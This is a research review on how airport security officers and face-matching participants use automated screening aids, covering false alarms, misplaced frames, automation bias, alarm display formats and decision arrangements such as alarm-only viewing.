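An explosives detection system sometimes raises a false alarm on a bag that contains a knife. The bag still needs a search, but an officer who concentrates on disproving the alarm may overlook the knife. Huegli and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiment. They recruited 112 officers from one airport and analysed the results of 99, excluding seven with unusually low detection rates and six who had not completed all trials.

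Each officer judged 534 images and had 15 seconds for each. Of these images, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. For all three groups of officers, the aid marked 48 of the bombs and raised 32 incorrect alarms. The groups differed only in where the incorrect alarms fell.

| Condition | Incorrect alarms on harmless bags | On bags with a gun | On bags with a knife | Bombs detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
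| False alarms only | 32 | 0 | 0 | 93% |
| Miscues only | 0 | 16 | 16 | 92% |
| Both | 16 | 8 | 8 | 90% |

The detection rate for knives was about 8 percentage points lower in the conditions with miscues than in the one without. Detection of guns, which are larger and vary less in shape, fell less, and detection of bombs did not differ significantly between the groups. The false alarm rate on harmless bags did not differ significantly either, although one group saw 32 wrong frames on these bags and another saw none. This is encouraging because it indicates that officers rarely trusted an alarm just because the aid had raised it.

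The 8-point loss in knife detection probably understates the effect of a single miscue. In the group with only miscues, half of the knife images had a misplaced frame. If the whole loss came from those images, officers detected about 16 percentage points fewer of the knives in them. In the mixed group, only a quarter of the knife images had a misplaced frame, but knife detection was about equally poor. On the same assumption, the loss on those images would be around 32 points.

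Huegli and colleagues suggest that officers in the miscues-only group learned that a wrong alarm meant another prohibited item somewhere in the bag. They could have learned this from the 66 practice images they began with, because they received feedback after each one. Every alarm in that group fell on a bag with some kind of threat. No real aid could achieve this, so the mixed condition is more realistic.

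Officers may have missed the knives because the red frame captured their attention and left less time for the rest of the image, or because they stopped searching once they had dealt with the frame. People who have found one target are known to overlook a second, particularly when it looks different from the first, and judging a red frame may produce the same feeling of having finished. According to *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, over-reliance on computer marks is an important predictor of bad outcomes in medical imaging. However, Huegli and colleagues found no difference in response times between the groups, so their results don't support the idea that miscues simply made officers hurry. They did not track the officers' eyes, so nobody knows whether the officers never looked at the knives or looked and failed to recognise them.

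Students did much worse in an earlier experiment by Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005), in which they searched greyscale X-ray images for knives. Huegli and colleagues report that the students benefited when the aid marked the right place but missed most of the knives when it marked the wrong one. Goh's related dissertation, *Effects of Automation Failures During a Visual Inspection Task* (2005), calls this risk "attentional tunneling". A circle around an object narrows the search, but it can also lead people to neglect everything outside it.

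Huegli and colleagues think that colour images may have protected their officers, since colour makes prohibited items stand out. The officers and students also differed in training, and their aids were designed to detect different things. The students' aid was designed to detect knives, so a mark implied that a knife was in that place. A frame from an explosives detection system gives no information about knives, so an officer who fully understood this would have no reason to search for them less carefully. Detection still fell, which suggests that the frame affected the officers' search whatever they believed about the aid.

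At checkpoints, accidental miscues should be much less common than in the experiment. An aid with a false alarm rate of 7% would put a misplaced frame on 7% of bags with knives, assuming it is as likely to give a false alarm on those bags as on others. If detection fell by 16 to 32 percentage points on the miscued bags, overall knife detection would fall by only one or two points. At a false alarm rate of 20%, it would fall by about three to six points. Huegli and colleagues expect each miscue to do more harm in practice, because people search less well when threats are rare. These averages would not apply to a deliberate decoy, a danger the National Research Council described in 1999, because the attacker would make sure that the alarm went off.

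CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 34* recommends telling officers to inspect the whole image after an alarm. The original article goes further and recommends searching every alarmed bag. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that an instruction would be enough. The researchers had told all the officers beforehand that an alarm could be false while a gun or knife lay elsewhere in the bag, but the officers still missed more knives.

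### Misses, complacency and automation bias

An omission error occurs when an officer overlooks a threat that the aid also missed. Researchers usually attribute these errors to complacency or automation bias. Complacency means checking an aid less than its reliability warrants, typically after a long run of correct results. Automation bias means using the aid's output as a shortcut instead of searching and judging for oneself. It can lead to omission errors when the aid raises no alarm and to commission errors when people act on a false alarm.

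The most likely mechanism is that officers stop searching sooner when the aid shows no frame. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* also predicts, from a model of visual search, that people with an aid should end their searches of target-free images earlier. Experience will rarely correct this habit. Officers learn at the search table that an alarm was false, but nobody opens a bag that both the aid and the officer have passed.

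However, even an officer who makes the best possible use of an aid will overlook more of the threats it misses than when working alone, so omission errors do not prove complacency. In the earlier example, the officer alone detects 70% of threats and the aid detects 75%, both with a false alarm rate of 7%. If their errors are independent, an officer who adjusts the criterion ideally to each of the aid's verdicts detects only about 45% of the threats that the aid missed, but about 96% of those it marked. Together they detect about 83% of threats with a false alarm rate of about 4%, both better than the officer alone. This officer would be complacent only if he or she detected less than 45% of the threats that the aid missed.

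Huegli and colleagues argue that the officers in their study were not complacent. The officers accepted far more of the correct alarms than of the incorrect ones. Those in the miscues-only group accepted the fewest incorrect alarms, which suggests that they had adapted to the kind of error the aid made. The researchers believe officers cannot become complacent about an aid when only 48 of its 80 alarms are correct.

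This is good evidence that officers checked the alarms, but complacency mostly concerns the images without an alarm. An officer can distrust every alarm and still feel reassured when there is none. Experience at a checkpoint would support both attitudes, since nearly all alarms are false and nearly all unflagged bags are harmless. Compliance with alarms therefore doesn't show how carefully officers search the unflagged images.

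The bombs that the aid missed are a better test of whether officers still look for bombs themselves. If officers accepted all 48 correct alarms, they must also have found between 60% and 72% of the 16 bombs without an alarm to reach overall detection rates of 90–93%. If they dismissed any correct alarms, they must have found more. Officers were clearly still looking for bombs themselves. The 2020 experiment supports this, because officers found most complete bombs even with an aid that missed almost four in five.

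The 2025 experiment had no group that worked without the aid. Officers alone might have found 70% of those 16 bombs, in which case the aid did no harm, or 95%, in which case it did. The knife results also count against a broad claim that officers stayed fully alert. Officers recognised most misplaced frames as wrong but still found fewer knives, so rejecting a wrong alarm does not guarantee a complete search.

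An aid that seldom makes visible mistakes may be more dangerous in this respect. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which people compared faces with an algorithm's help. Participants first completed a round in which all the advice was correct and they received feedback on their own answers. Afterwards they relied on the advice more and made more errors when it was wrong. They seem to have become complacent within a single session, and an officer may work with the same aid for years.

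It is less clear that aids erode officers' own skill. In Goh's dissertation, participants searched luggage images first with an aid and then without it, as they would have to if the system broke down. In the second session, they did better than people who had never had an aid. The advantage was greatest for those who used the more reliable version of the circle, perhaps because it made them look at the targets for longer.

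### Wrong verdicts in face matching

At an identity check, a wrong verdict from the software can change the officer's judgement, even though there are only two faces to compare and no crowded image in which to misdirect the officer's search. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured this effect with 376 volunteers, who rated on paper whether 12 pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers saw each pair with a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or another human. Each pair had the correct label for about half of these volunteers and the wrong one for the rest.

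The positive response here is "same person". A false positive therefore means accepting an impostor, and a lower criterion means accepting people more readily.

| Label | Different people accepted as the same | Same person correctly accepted | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

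The labels shifted the criterion, while the differences in d′ were within the margin of error. Howard and colleagues concluded that the labels had changed how similar two faces had to look to count as a match, rather than distracting volunteers from the faces, as Fysh and Bindemann had suggested for their own results. Volunteers were more likely to distrust other people's judgement than a computer's (18% compared with 8%), yet both kinds of label influenced them equally. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the influence was stronger when faces were partly hidden.

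The effect was modest in absolute terms. A wrong "same person" label led volunteers to accept about six more impostors in every hundred. But these labels were wrong half the time, and people might follow a system more closely if they knew it was usually right.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, simulated an automated face matching system. They asked 129 people to judge 78 pairs of faces before and after seeing the system's verdict, and told them truthfully that 92.3% of the verdicts would be correct. Seeing the verdicts raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's. On the six pairs the system got wrong, accuracy fell by 31% to 45% of its initial level, depending on how long participants had seen the faces.

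When the system was right and their first answer was wrong, Hua's participants switched to the correct answer roughly half the time, only a little more often than they switched to the system's wrong answers. Airport officers were much better at telling correct alarms from false ones, but they could study the marked object. Hua's participants saw the verdict after the faces had disappeared, so they could rely only on their memory and confidence, whereas a border officer can usually look again. When the system was wrong, participants switched to its answer on 33% of the pairs where they had first guessed and 7% of those where they had felt certain.

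Looking at the faces again may help officers less than one would hope. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier evidence that people and algorithms tend to fail on the same pairs of faces. If so, the officer's check is least reliable on the pairs the algorithm gets wrong. Randomly assigned labels, like those of Howard and colleagues, don't reproduce this problem, because many of the wrong labels fall on pairs that people find easy.

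People also reject correct verdicts. Mueller and colleagues used a real system that made no errors on their 160 pairs, and told participants that its accuracy on earlier tests was above 99.9%. Copying its answers would have given a perfect score, but nobody got one. Participants who saw yes-or-no verdicts leaned more towards "match" than those who saw a similarity score. The verdicts may not have caused this, because a separate group that saw no computer output leaned towards "match" about as much as the verdict group did before seeing each verdict. Only 10% of the pairs showed different people, which could account for most of the bias.

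If people can neither spot an aid's wrong verdicts nor accept all its correct ones, an airport might try to adjust their trust by warning them about the aid. Kokje and colleagues tested the effect of such a warning on 94 participants. All of them used the same algorithm, which was right on about 93% of pairs, but the researchers described its accuracy as 95% in one block, 70% in another and unknown in a third. Participants resisted wrong verdicts better when they thought the accuracy was 70% or did not know it. However, in the 70% block they also rejected more of the correct verdicts, which were about 13 times as common as the wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was no better than in the 95% block.

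## Does it matter how the aid presents its advice and who decides?

Telling people that an aid makes mistakes has done little to help them catch those mistakes. An airport can also change how the aid presents its advice, for example by having the software show how certain it is, or change what happens to a bag after an alarm. Experiments on how advice is presented have mostly used students and have had mixed results. The evidence on who should decide is stronger, partly because much of the answer follows from simple arithmetic.

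### A general warning or a frame

An aid can warn that something in the bag looks suspicious, or it can mark the suspect object. Researchers call these indirect and direct cues. A metal detector that only beeps gives an indirect cue, because its warning applies to the whole person.

A frame can prevent errors that a general warning cannot. Suppose an officer working alone misses 30 knives in 100, never looking at 15 of them and mistaking the other 15 for something harmless. A correct frame would make the officer look at almost every knife it marked, while a general warning can only make the officer search longer and accept weaker evidence of a threat. But a general warning cannot draw the officer's eyes to the wrong part of the bag, as a misplaced frame can.

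Whether an aid should frame suspicious objects should depend on how often the frames mark the right and the wrong object, which favours using them at a checkpoint. If a prohibited-item detection system finds 80% of knives and raises a false alarm on 5% of bags, then of 100 bags that each contain a knife, 80 would have the knife framed correctly. The system would miss the knife in the other 20, and about one of those would have a frame only on some other object.

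A frame also lets the officer check the advice. If the frame surrounds a plastic box, the officer can dismiss the alarm at a glance instead of having to decide whether to believe the word "threat" on its own. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Some cues are more equal than others*, tested how much this depends on the framed object. They asked 120 psychology students to look for guns and knives in 256 greyscale images of cabin bags, half of which contained a weapon. Some students saw false alarms on objects that resembled a weapon, such as a strut in a wheeled case, while the others saw them on objects that did not. The students' d′ was 2.14 with the plausible false alarms and 2.57 with the implausible ones. They also followed more of the aid's alarms when the false ones were plausible (79% compared with 70%), although the paper's abstract states the reverse.

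As detection software improves, its remaining false alarms will probably fall on objects that look like weapons, and people are worst at rejecting those alarms. Chavaillaz and colleagues warn that a more capable aid could therefore make the officer's performance worse. But their comparison held the number of false alarms constant, whereas a better aid should also raise fewer.

A frame does not stop people from underusing a good aid. The more reliable aid in this experiment was right on about 91% of images and had a d′ of 2.75 by itself, but the students who used it averaged 2.48, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Students with an aid that was right on only 72% of images averaged 2.23, well above that aid's own 1.27. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes such a shortfall as a frequent result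 of people relying too little on alarm systems.

According to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026), software on computed tomography scanners colours the suspect region within the three-dimensional image, and some interfaces let the officer view that region in isolation. The isolated view removes the clutter around a suspected explosive, but it also hides the rest of the bag, so an officer who clears the object still has to check the full image for other threats, such as knives.

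### Yes or no, or degrees of certainty

A graded alarm conveys some information that a yes-or-no verdict leaves out. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* compared the two in a simulated subway checkpoint. The yes-or-no aid displayed "Danger" or "Safe". The graded aid added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for uncertain cases. Both aids put a red rectangle around any item they detected.

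The settings in the study show how much more information a graded message could give the user. The table gives the share of images with each message that contained a forbidden item, when 30% of all images contained one.

| Message | Aid right on 70% of images | Aid right on 90% of images |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no: "Danger" | 50% | 79% |
| Yes-or-no: "Safe" | 16% | 5% |
| Graded: "Danger" | 69% | 89% |
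| Graded: "Warning" | 41% | 43% |
| Graded: "Possible safe" | 20% | 22% |
| Graded: "Safe" | 9% | 2% |

Eighteen graduate students at Tsinghua University each judged 100 images with each form of advice, with nine seconds per image. The aid was right on 70% of images for six students, 80% for another six and 90% for the remaining six. In the 90% group, average d′ was 1.87 with graded alarms and about 2.8 with the yes-or-no alarm, compared with 2.56 for the aid alone.

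The study recommends graded alarms for less reliable aids and yes-or-no alarms for very reliable ones, but its data barely support the first recommendation. At 70% and 80% reliability, the two forms of alarm did not differ significantly. The support for graded alarms at those levels comes mostly from interviews in which students with the least reliable aid said they wanted more information from it.

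The difference at 90% was significant, and a weak group cannot explain it because the same people used both alarms. But there were only six of them, and each student's hit rate in a block depended on about 30 images, so one or two students who misread "Possible safe" could have lowered the average a lot. The study also recruited 21 students and analysed 18, but gives a reason for only one of the three exclusions, that of the man who did worse than the aid. With graded alarms, the 90% group's average sensitivity was lower than the aid's, so a similar rule applied to that block would have removed at least one more person.

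In the larger dot task described earlier, showing the strength of the aid's evidence brought no extra gain either. So graded advice has not yet been shown to help, and the evidence that it does harm comes from six students. An airport has no good reason yet to choose or reject an aid because it displays confidence scores.

### Explaining where the aid goes wrong

People might use an aid better if they understood why it fails. Chavaillaz and colleagues tested this in the same experiment that used plausible and implausible false alarms. They told all 120 students that the aid could be wrong, but explained to only half of them that the software can mistake a harmless object for a weapon because the two look alike.

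The explanation slowed the students down without improving detection or changing their trust in the aid. Students with the explanation took 1.59 seconds to report a weapon, compared with 1.37 seconds for the others. With the less reliable aid, they also took 4.50 seconds instead of 3.54 to clear a harmless bag. At 200 bags an hour, an extra second per bag adds up to more than three minutes of each hour, which would be worthwhile if the explanation helped catch more weapons.

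The explanation also did not correct students' view of how good the aid was. They underestimated the more reliable aid by about 20 percentage points and the less reliable one by about 10, with or without the explanation.

Several features of the experiment made the explanation unlikely to help. It was short, and the students only read it. Everyone also practised on 32 images with feedback, so the students without an explanation had already seen the aid make mistakes. The experiment therefore compared people who knew that the aid could fail with people who also knew why. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest testing longer, interactive training with examples of wrongly framed objects. They also advise testing any such measure on working officers before an airport adopts it.

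Several earlier studies did find that people trusted an automated system more after its failures were explained, but in most of them the participants only rated the system and never used it. The wording used to describe a system's accuracy may also matter. In an experiment by Lacson and others, cited by Chavaillaz and colleagues, people told that a system was right 80% of the time were less inclined to accept its "no target" verdicts than people told that it was wrong 20% of the time. The wording did not affect their performance.

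An aid can also explain each alarm as it occurs by naming the suspected object. In CASRA's survey of suppliers, most prohibited-item systems could do this, either with a written label or with a different frame colour for each category. Some let the airport choose how detailed the categories are. CASRA cautions that finer categories inevitably bring more classification errors. If an aid labels a pair of scissors "knife", an officer who sees that it isn't a knife may clear the bag, even though the alarm was justified.

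### Fixed and rotatable images

How well an officer can judge an alarm also depends on the image. Hold baggage screening is a good setting to test this, because officers there inspect only the bags that the explosives detection system has flagged.

*Detecting bombs in hold baggage* (Latscha, Merks and colleagues, 2025) tested 51 professional hold-baggage officers. The researchers randomly assigned each officer to see every bag either in two fixed views or as a three-dimensional image that the officer could rotate and slice. Both groups judged the same 256 bags at the same image quality, and half of the bags contained a bomb.

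Officers with three-dimensional images detected more of the bombs, and their false alarm rate did not differ significantly from the other group's. The advantage held for both d′ and dₐ. It was most valuable for cluttered bags, where a bomb is likely to lie behind something else. The officers had never used three-dimensional hold-baggage screening at work and had practised with it only briefly, so trained officers might gain more.

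Officers who used three-dimensional images also took longer. The difference was significant only for harmless, cluttered bags, which suggests that officers spent the extra time turning and slicing the images that needed it. CASRA nevertheless describes three-dimensional screening as more efficient overall, because the scanners that produce these images raise fewer false alarms. That may well be true, but that advantage comes from the scanners' detection software, and the experiment tested only the display.

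Keeping image quality equal was necessary for a fair comparison of the two formats, but it also removed a real disadvantage of computed tomography, its lower spatial resolution. CASRA notes that earlier work had suggested poorer image quality could reduce the benefit of the third dimension. Officers using these scanners at an airport can rotate the image but see it at the lower resolution, so they may gain less than those in the experiment.

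### Who decides about an alarm?

Even with a clear image, an officer who has the last word will sometimes clear a bag that contains a threat the aid had found. How much this costs depends on three quantities:

- A is the aid's hit rate.
- C is the officer's compliance with correct alarms, the share of them that the officer accepts.
- D is the share of threats missed by the aid that the officer detects.

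As an invented example, suppose A is 80%, C is 70% and D is 50%. Of every 100 threats, the aid marks 80. Under on-screen alarm resolution, the officer accepts 56 of these alarms and clears the other 24 bags. The officer also finds 10 of the 20 threats that the aid missed, for a total of 66. Under automated decision, all 80 marked bags go to the search table, and the officer still finds 10 of the other 20 threats. In alarm-only viewing with on-screen resolution, the officer accepts the same 56 alarms but never sees the 20 threats that the aid missed.

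The number of searches also matters. With a false alarm rate of 7%, the aid flags 70 of every 1,000 harmless bags. Suppose the officer accepts 20% of these false alarms and wrongly reports 3% of the harmless bags without an alarm. The table shows the consequences.

| Arrangement | Threats detected | In the example | Harmless bags searched per 1,000 | Images of harmless bags judged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
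| On-screen alarm resolution | AC + (1 − A)D | 66% | 42 | 1,000 |
| Automated decision | A + (1 − A)D | 90% | 98 | 930 |
| Alarm-only viewing with on-screen resolution | AC | 56% | 14 | 70 |

The formulas assume that the search table finds every threat that reaches it. If it found only 90% of them, all three detection rates would fall by a tenth.

In this example, letting the officer overrule the aid loses more threats than the officer's own search finds. The aid alone would detect 80% of threats if every alarmed bag were sent to a search and every other bag released unseen, whereas on-screen alarm resolution detects 66%. To do as well as the aid alone, the officer would have to accept at least 87.5% of correct alarms, so that the threats cleared by mistake numbered no more than the ten the officer found without help.

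Moving from on-screen resolution to automated decision raises detection by A(1 − C), the correct alarms that the officer would have dismissed. This amount cannot be negative, so automated decision detects at least as many threats if D stays the same. But D may change, because officers who know that someone else deals with the alarms may search the remaining images more carefully, or may assume that the dangerous bags have already been removed.

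In 2018, Hättenschwiler and colleagues ran two experiments with officers from two international airports, comparing on-screen alarm resolution, automated decision and work without an aid. Officer and aid together detected threats best under automated decision. The whole system's false alarm rate was slightly higher, but the researchers judged it acceptable for a working checkpoint. They recommended that airports consider automated decision instead of on-screen resolution.

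Experienced officers were already good at finding complete bombs, and the aid improved only their detection of bare explosives. Officers with less than a year in the job detected more of both with the aid.

In the doctoral thesis *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage*, Sterchi (2019), one of the researchers, draws a sharper conclusion from what appear to be the same experiments. When officers had the final say, the aid improved detection of complete bombs only among inexperienced officers. Detection of bare explosives rose only with automated decision, when officers could not overrule an alarm. The two accounts agree if the experienced officers' gain on bare explosives came from automated decision.

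This fits the later experiment in which airport officers dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. With an aid that has a hit rate of 80%, officers who did this would clear 40 of every 100 bags containing bare explosives despite a correct alarm. If they accepted 95% of correct alarms on knives, an invented but plausible figure, they would clear only four of every 100 bags containing knives despite a correct alarm.

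Airports could therefore treat the two kinds of alarm differently. Explosives alarms depend on material properties that officers can hardly judge from an image, so there is little benefit in having officers review them. When the alarm is for a weapon, officers can see whether the framed object is a knife or part of the case, and their review can avoid many searches while missing a few more weapons.

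### What the extra searches cost

In the example, automated decision more than doubles the number of harmless bags searched, from 42 to 98 per 1,000. In a lane that handles 200 bags an hour, these searches would rise from about eight an hour to about 20. If each search takes five minutes, one officer can complete 12 an hour. One officer could therefore keep up under on-screen resolution, but under automated decision bags would pile up unless the airport added a second officer.

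Sterchi studied such queues with discrete event simulation, a computer method that tracks each bag through every step of the checkpoint and records where it waits. The more false alarms the aid raised, the fewer bags passed through the checkpoint. More bags passed through with faster ways of resolving alarms and with officers who raised few false alarms themselves.

The aid's false alarm rate therefore largely determines whether automated decision is practical. At a 20% rate, the aid would send 200 of every 1,000 harmless bags to the search table, in addition to any the officer flagged, which CASRA has called unworkable. At 1%, it would send ten, and letting officers overrule the alarms would prevent only eight of those searches if they still accepted 20% of false alarms. An airport with such an aid would have little reason to let officers overrule it and risk their dismissing a correct alarm.

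### The case for alarm-only viewing

Automated decision reduces the officer's control over flagged bags, whereas alarm-only viewing means the officer doesn't see unflagged bags at all. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* uses "automated decision" for a setting that this report calls alarm-only viewing, in which the aid hid every image it judged safe and students rechecked the rest. The study reports no d′ for this setting because hiding images changes the task.

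The study did ask the students how they felt about this setting. The 70% and 80% groups gave it their lowest ratings for faith, while the 90% group rated it highest on every measure of trust. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but the students with the 70% aid had good reason to be uneasy, because it would have hidden nine of the 30 forbidden items in every 100 images. Even the 90% aid would have hidden three.

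Alarm-only viewing is already normal practice for hold baggage, according to CASRA's description of the process. Passengers can't reach the hold during the flight, so officers look only for bombs, and one explosives detection system covers the whole task. Cabin bags need a second aid for weapons.

Suppliers say the change is near. Smiths Detection says that scanners meeting the C3 standard bring checkpoints closer to "fully automated, alarm only viewing". Simpson goes further in *Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image Interpretation*, writing that in many environments AI now resolves most routine screening decisions and officers increasingly step in only when the system is uncertain. This is a vendor's claim, since Simpson is responsible for training at Smiths Detection, which sells both the scanners and the software. The claim describes hold baggage better than European cabin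 lanes, where the company received its approval covering alarm-only viewing in April 2026.

The best argument for the change is that it could give officers more time for each image. In the example, they would judge 70 images of harmless bags instead of 1,000, so if the airport kept the same staff, they could study each image about 14 times as long. To match the 66% detection rate of on-screen resolution, they would need to accept 82.5% of correct alarms instead of 70%. With the extra time, they might manage that for cluttered bags, especially if they can rotate the image. An airport that cut staff in proportion would lose this benefit.

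Officers would also see threats more often. If 3% of bags contained a real, projected or simulated threat, about 26% of the images that reach an officer with the example aid would contain one. This should help, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. But the benefit depends on continued testing. If one bag in a million contained a threat and the airport ran no tests, an officer would still see only one threat in about 87,500 images.

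Software doesn't get tired or distracted when it searches unflagged images, and CASRA thinks it probably needs less contrast than a person does to pick out a prohibited item. If officers rarely find anything that the aid has missed, they achieve very little by spending hours on these images.

### The case against it

Alarm-only viewing reduces detection by (1 − A)D, the share of threats that the aid misses but the officer would have found. The experiments suggest that officers find many of the threats that the aid misses. In the 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues, the aid missed a quarter of the bombs, and officers must have found at least 60% of those to reach their overall detection rates. Hiding the unflagged images would therefore have let through at least 15 more bombs in every 100.

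That figure comes from a simulated aid, and the bombs it missed may not be those that real software would miss. If real software and officers fail on the same cluttered bags, D will be lower and alarm-only viewing will add fewer misses. But if the aid's hit rate is 75%, even a D of 20% would add five misses for every 100 threats.

An average is also a poor guide to detection when an attacker knows what the software misses. For a weapon that the aid never recognises, A is zero. If D is 50%, on-screen resolution and automated decision each still detect half of those weapons, but alarm-only viewing detects none.

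Such weapons are a realistic concern. In February 2026, the EU Global Threats programme released a study of automated weapons detection in baggage and fast parcel post. Law enforcement and customs authorities had reported a rise in seized firearm parts relative to complete guns. Smugglers can split these parts between several bags or shipments, and many are small and hard to detect. Some weapons also contain new materials, such as polymers mixed with carbon, whose density makes them look different in an X-ray image. Officers may not recognise these parts either, so D could be well below 50%.

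The study calls the systems "data constrained" because training images of rare parts are expensive to obtain. It proposes a shared European library of X-ray images for training and testing, and certification standards that draw on the experience of firearms trafficking investigators. Most suppliers in CASRA's earlier survey said their products could already detect ammunition and gun parts such as magazines. Some had trained their software partly on synthetic images, made by inserting a picture of a threat into a picture of a harmless bag. This helps with the shortage, but somebody still has to obtain and scan the part first.

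Official approval reduces the uncertainty but does not remove it. The two prohibited-item detection systems with European approval in April 2026 had met a common standard, which is better evidence than marketing material. But an outsider still can't determine A for either product, and testing the software alone cannot provide values for C or D.

An airport could estimate all three before changing anything by running the software in the background while officers continued to view every image. Covert tests would measure how many threats the software marked and how many officers found without its help. A trial with the frames switched on would measure how many correct alarms officers accepted. If officers found almost none of the threats that the software missed, hiding the unflagged images would lead to few additional missed threats. If they found half, the airport would need another way to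 catch those threats before it let the bags through unseen.

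## Which officers gain from an aid, and what limits do they all share?

Averages for how well officers use an aid hide large differences between people. In *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015), 187 US officers inspected images at their own pace for two hours. The slowest got through 85 bags and the fastest completed all 1,000. The same aid is unlikely to help such different people equally. Researchers have studied differences in skill most closely.

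### Officers and students with the same aid

In their 2019 experiment, Chavaillaz and colleagues compared 30 certified airport officers with 31 students who had never screened baggage. They excluded one student for very poor results, which left 15 officers and 15 students with an aid, and the same numbers without one.

Each person searched 265 greyscale images of cabin bags for a gun or a knife. The aid had three levels of support, and people could switch between them at any time. The lowest level showed nothing, the middle level put a red frame around the whole bag with the word "Target" above it, and the highest level framed the suspect object itself. The aid never missed a weapon, but it was right only 75% of the time because it produced false alarms and miscues in equal numbers. The researchers told participants only that the aid might sometimes fail.

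| | Officers, no aid | Officers with aid | Students, no aid | Students with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d′ | 2.29 | 2.33 | 1.15 | 1.49 |
| Criterion c | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Weapons marked in the right place | 74% | 78% | 42% | 57% |
| Confidence in own ability (1–10) | 7.7 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Trust in the aid (1–7) | – | 4.3 | – | 4.0 |
| Support level chosen (1–3) | – | 2.2 | – | 2.7 |
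| Compliance | – | 76% | – | 58% |
| Reliance | – | 96% | – | 88% |

The aid improved the students' d′ and left the officers' almost unchanged, though students with the aid still did much worse than officers without it. The difference between the two gains was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), so the d′ results don't firmly establish that students gained more. Students did gain significantly more than officers in marking the weapon in the right place (p = 0.009).

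With the aid, the officers' criterion fell, so they reported threats more readily, although the paper's discussion describes the opposite shift. Their criterion and d′ together imply that they found about 84% of the weapons with the aid and 76% without it, while their false alarm rate rose from about 6% to 9%. Measured by d′, their sensitivity barely improved. Measured by dₐ, which seems to suit X-ray images better, it rose from about 2.0 to 2.2, while the students' rose from about 0.8 to 1.3. The officers' average also includes three who never switched the aid on.

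Officers and students did not differ significantly in how much support they chose, how often they switched levels or how much they said they trusted the aid. The aid had no significant effect on confidence or reported workload. The officers were almost 20 years older on average, so the groups differed in age as well as expertise.

### Why skilled officers have less to gain

Skilled officers have less to gain from an aid because they miss fewer threats that it could catch. The table applies Meyer and Kuchar's approximate formula to three officers using the aid from the earlier examples (d′ = 2.15). It shows the best each officer could do with the aid if officer and aid made independent errors and the false alarm rate stayed at 7%.

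| Officer's d′ alone | Best d′ with the aid | Threats detected alone | Threats detected with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.2 | 32% | 77% |
| 2.0 | 2.7 | 70% | 89% |
| 3.0 | 3.4 | 94% | 97% |

The least skilled officer gains most, but mainly by following the aid, which detects 75% on its own.

This partly explains the results of the 2019 experiment. If the 75% reliability applied to all images, the aid framed the right spot for 75% of the weapons. Without the aid, officers found 74% of the weapons and students found 42%, so students had far more to gain from looking at the spots the aid framed.

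But the officers also had room to improve. The aid was better than they were at the simpler task of judging whether a bag contained a weapon at all. Someone who reported a threat after every alarm and cleared every other bag would have found every weapon, with false alarms on 25% of the harmless bags. With the usual correction for perfect scores, this strategy gives a d′ of about 3.3, well above the officers' 2.33. Nobody had told the officers that the aid never missed a weapon, so they had little reason to take the absence of an alarm as proof that a bag was harmless.

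An officer can also be skilled at detecting one kind of threat but not another. For example, in the 2018 experiments by Hättenschwiler and colleagues, the aid helped experienced officers only with bare explosives. Chavaillaz and colleagues likewise note that their officers found guns and knives fairly easy to detect, and might have relied on the aid more if they had been looking for explosives. An airport that wants to know which officers will benefit should therefore measure unaided skill separately for each kind of threat.

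### Are skilled officers better at rejecting bad advice?

In theory, officers who are good at recognising weapons should also be good at rejecting an aid's false alarms. To reject a false alarm on the metal strut of a wheeled case, an officer has to recognise it as a strut, which takes much the same knowledge as recognising a knife. Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest that officers used the aid to confirm their own judgement, while students used it to form one, but they did not ask participants how they had used it.

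Their results give little direct support for the idea. A rough estimate from the group averages suggests that officers and students both accepted a little over a quarter of the false alarms, but officers reported about 84% of the bags that did contain a weapon and students about 67%. On this estimate, officers were better than students at accepting good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice.

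The officers' compliance (76%) almost matched the aid's reliability (75%), which Chavaillaz and colleagues take as a sign that officers judged the aid's accuracy better than students did. But, as in the experiment with three simulated aids, such a match can also come from simply recognising the threats, since about 80% of the bags that triggered an alarm contained a weapon.

### General trust, learned trust and self-confidence

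Researchers distinguish general trust, which people bring to any machine, from learned trust, which they develop by using a particular one. Suppose a new officer believes that computers are usually right, but a month of false alarms leaves her with little trust in her screening aid. She still sends most of the bags it flags to be searched because she doubts her own ability to recognise explosives.

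People also differ in how much they adjust their trust when an automated system's capabilities change. *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014) cites earlier studies that found this and suggest the difference may come from how trustworthy people expected automation to be in the first place.

Trust seems to matter when people decide whether to use an aid. Drzakowski argued in a university thesis that people decide separately whether to use an automated system and whether to check it for errors. She asked 253 undergraduates to search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives, and gave them the option of using an automatic screener. Their trust in the screener and their feelings about it both helped to predict these decisions.

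Trust is a poorer guide to whether people follow the advice once they have it. Chavaillaz and colleagues correlated the trust that people reported with what they did:

| | Officers (12) | Students (15) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and compliance | −0.06 | 0.56 |
| Trust and reliance | 0.01 | 0.00 |

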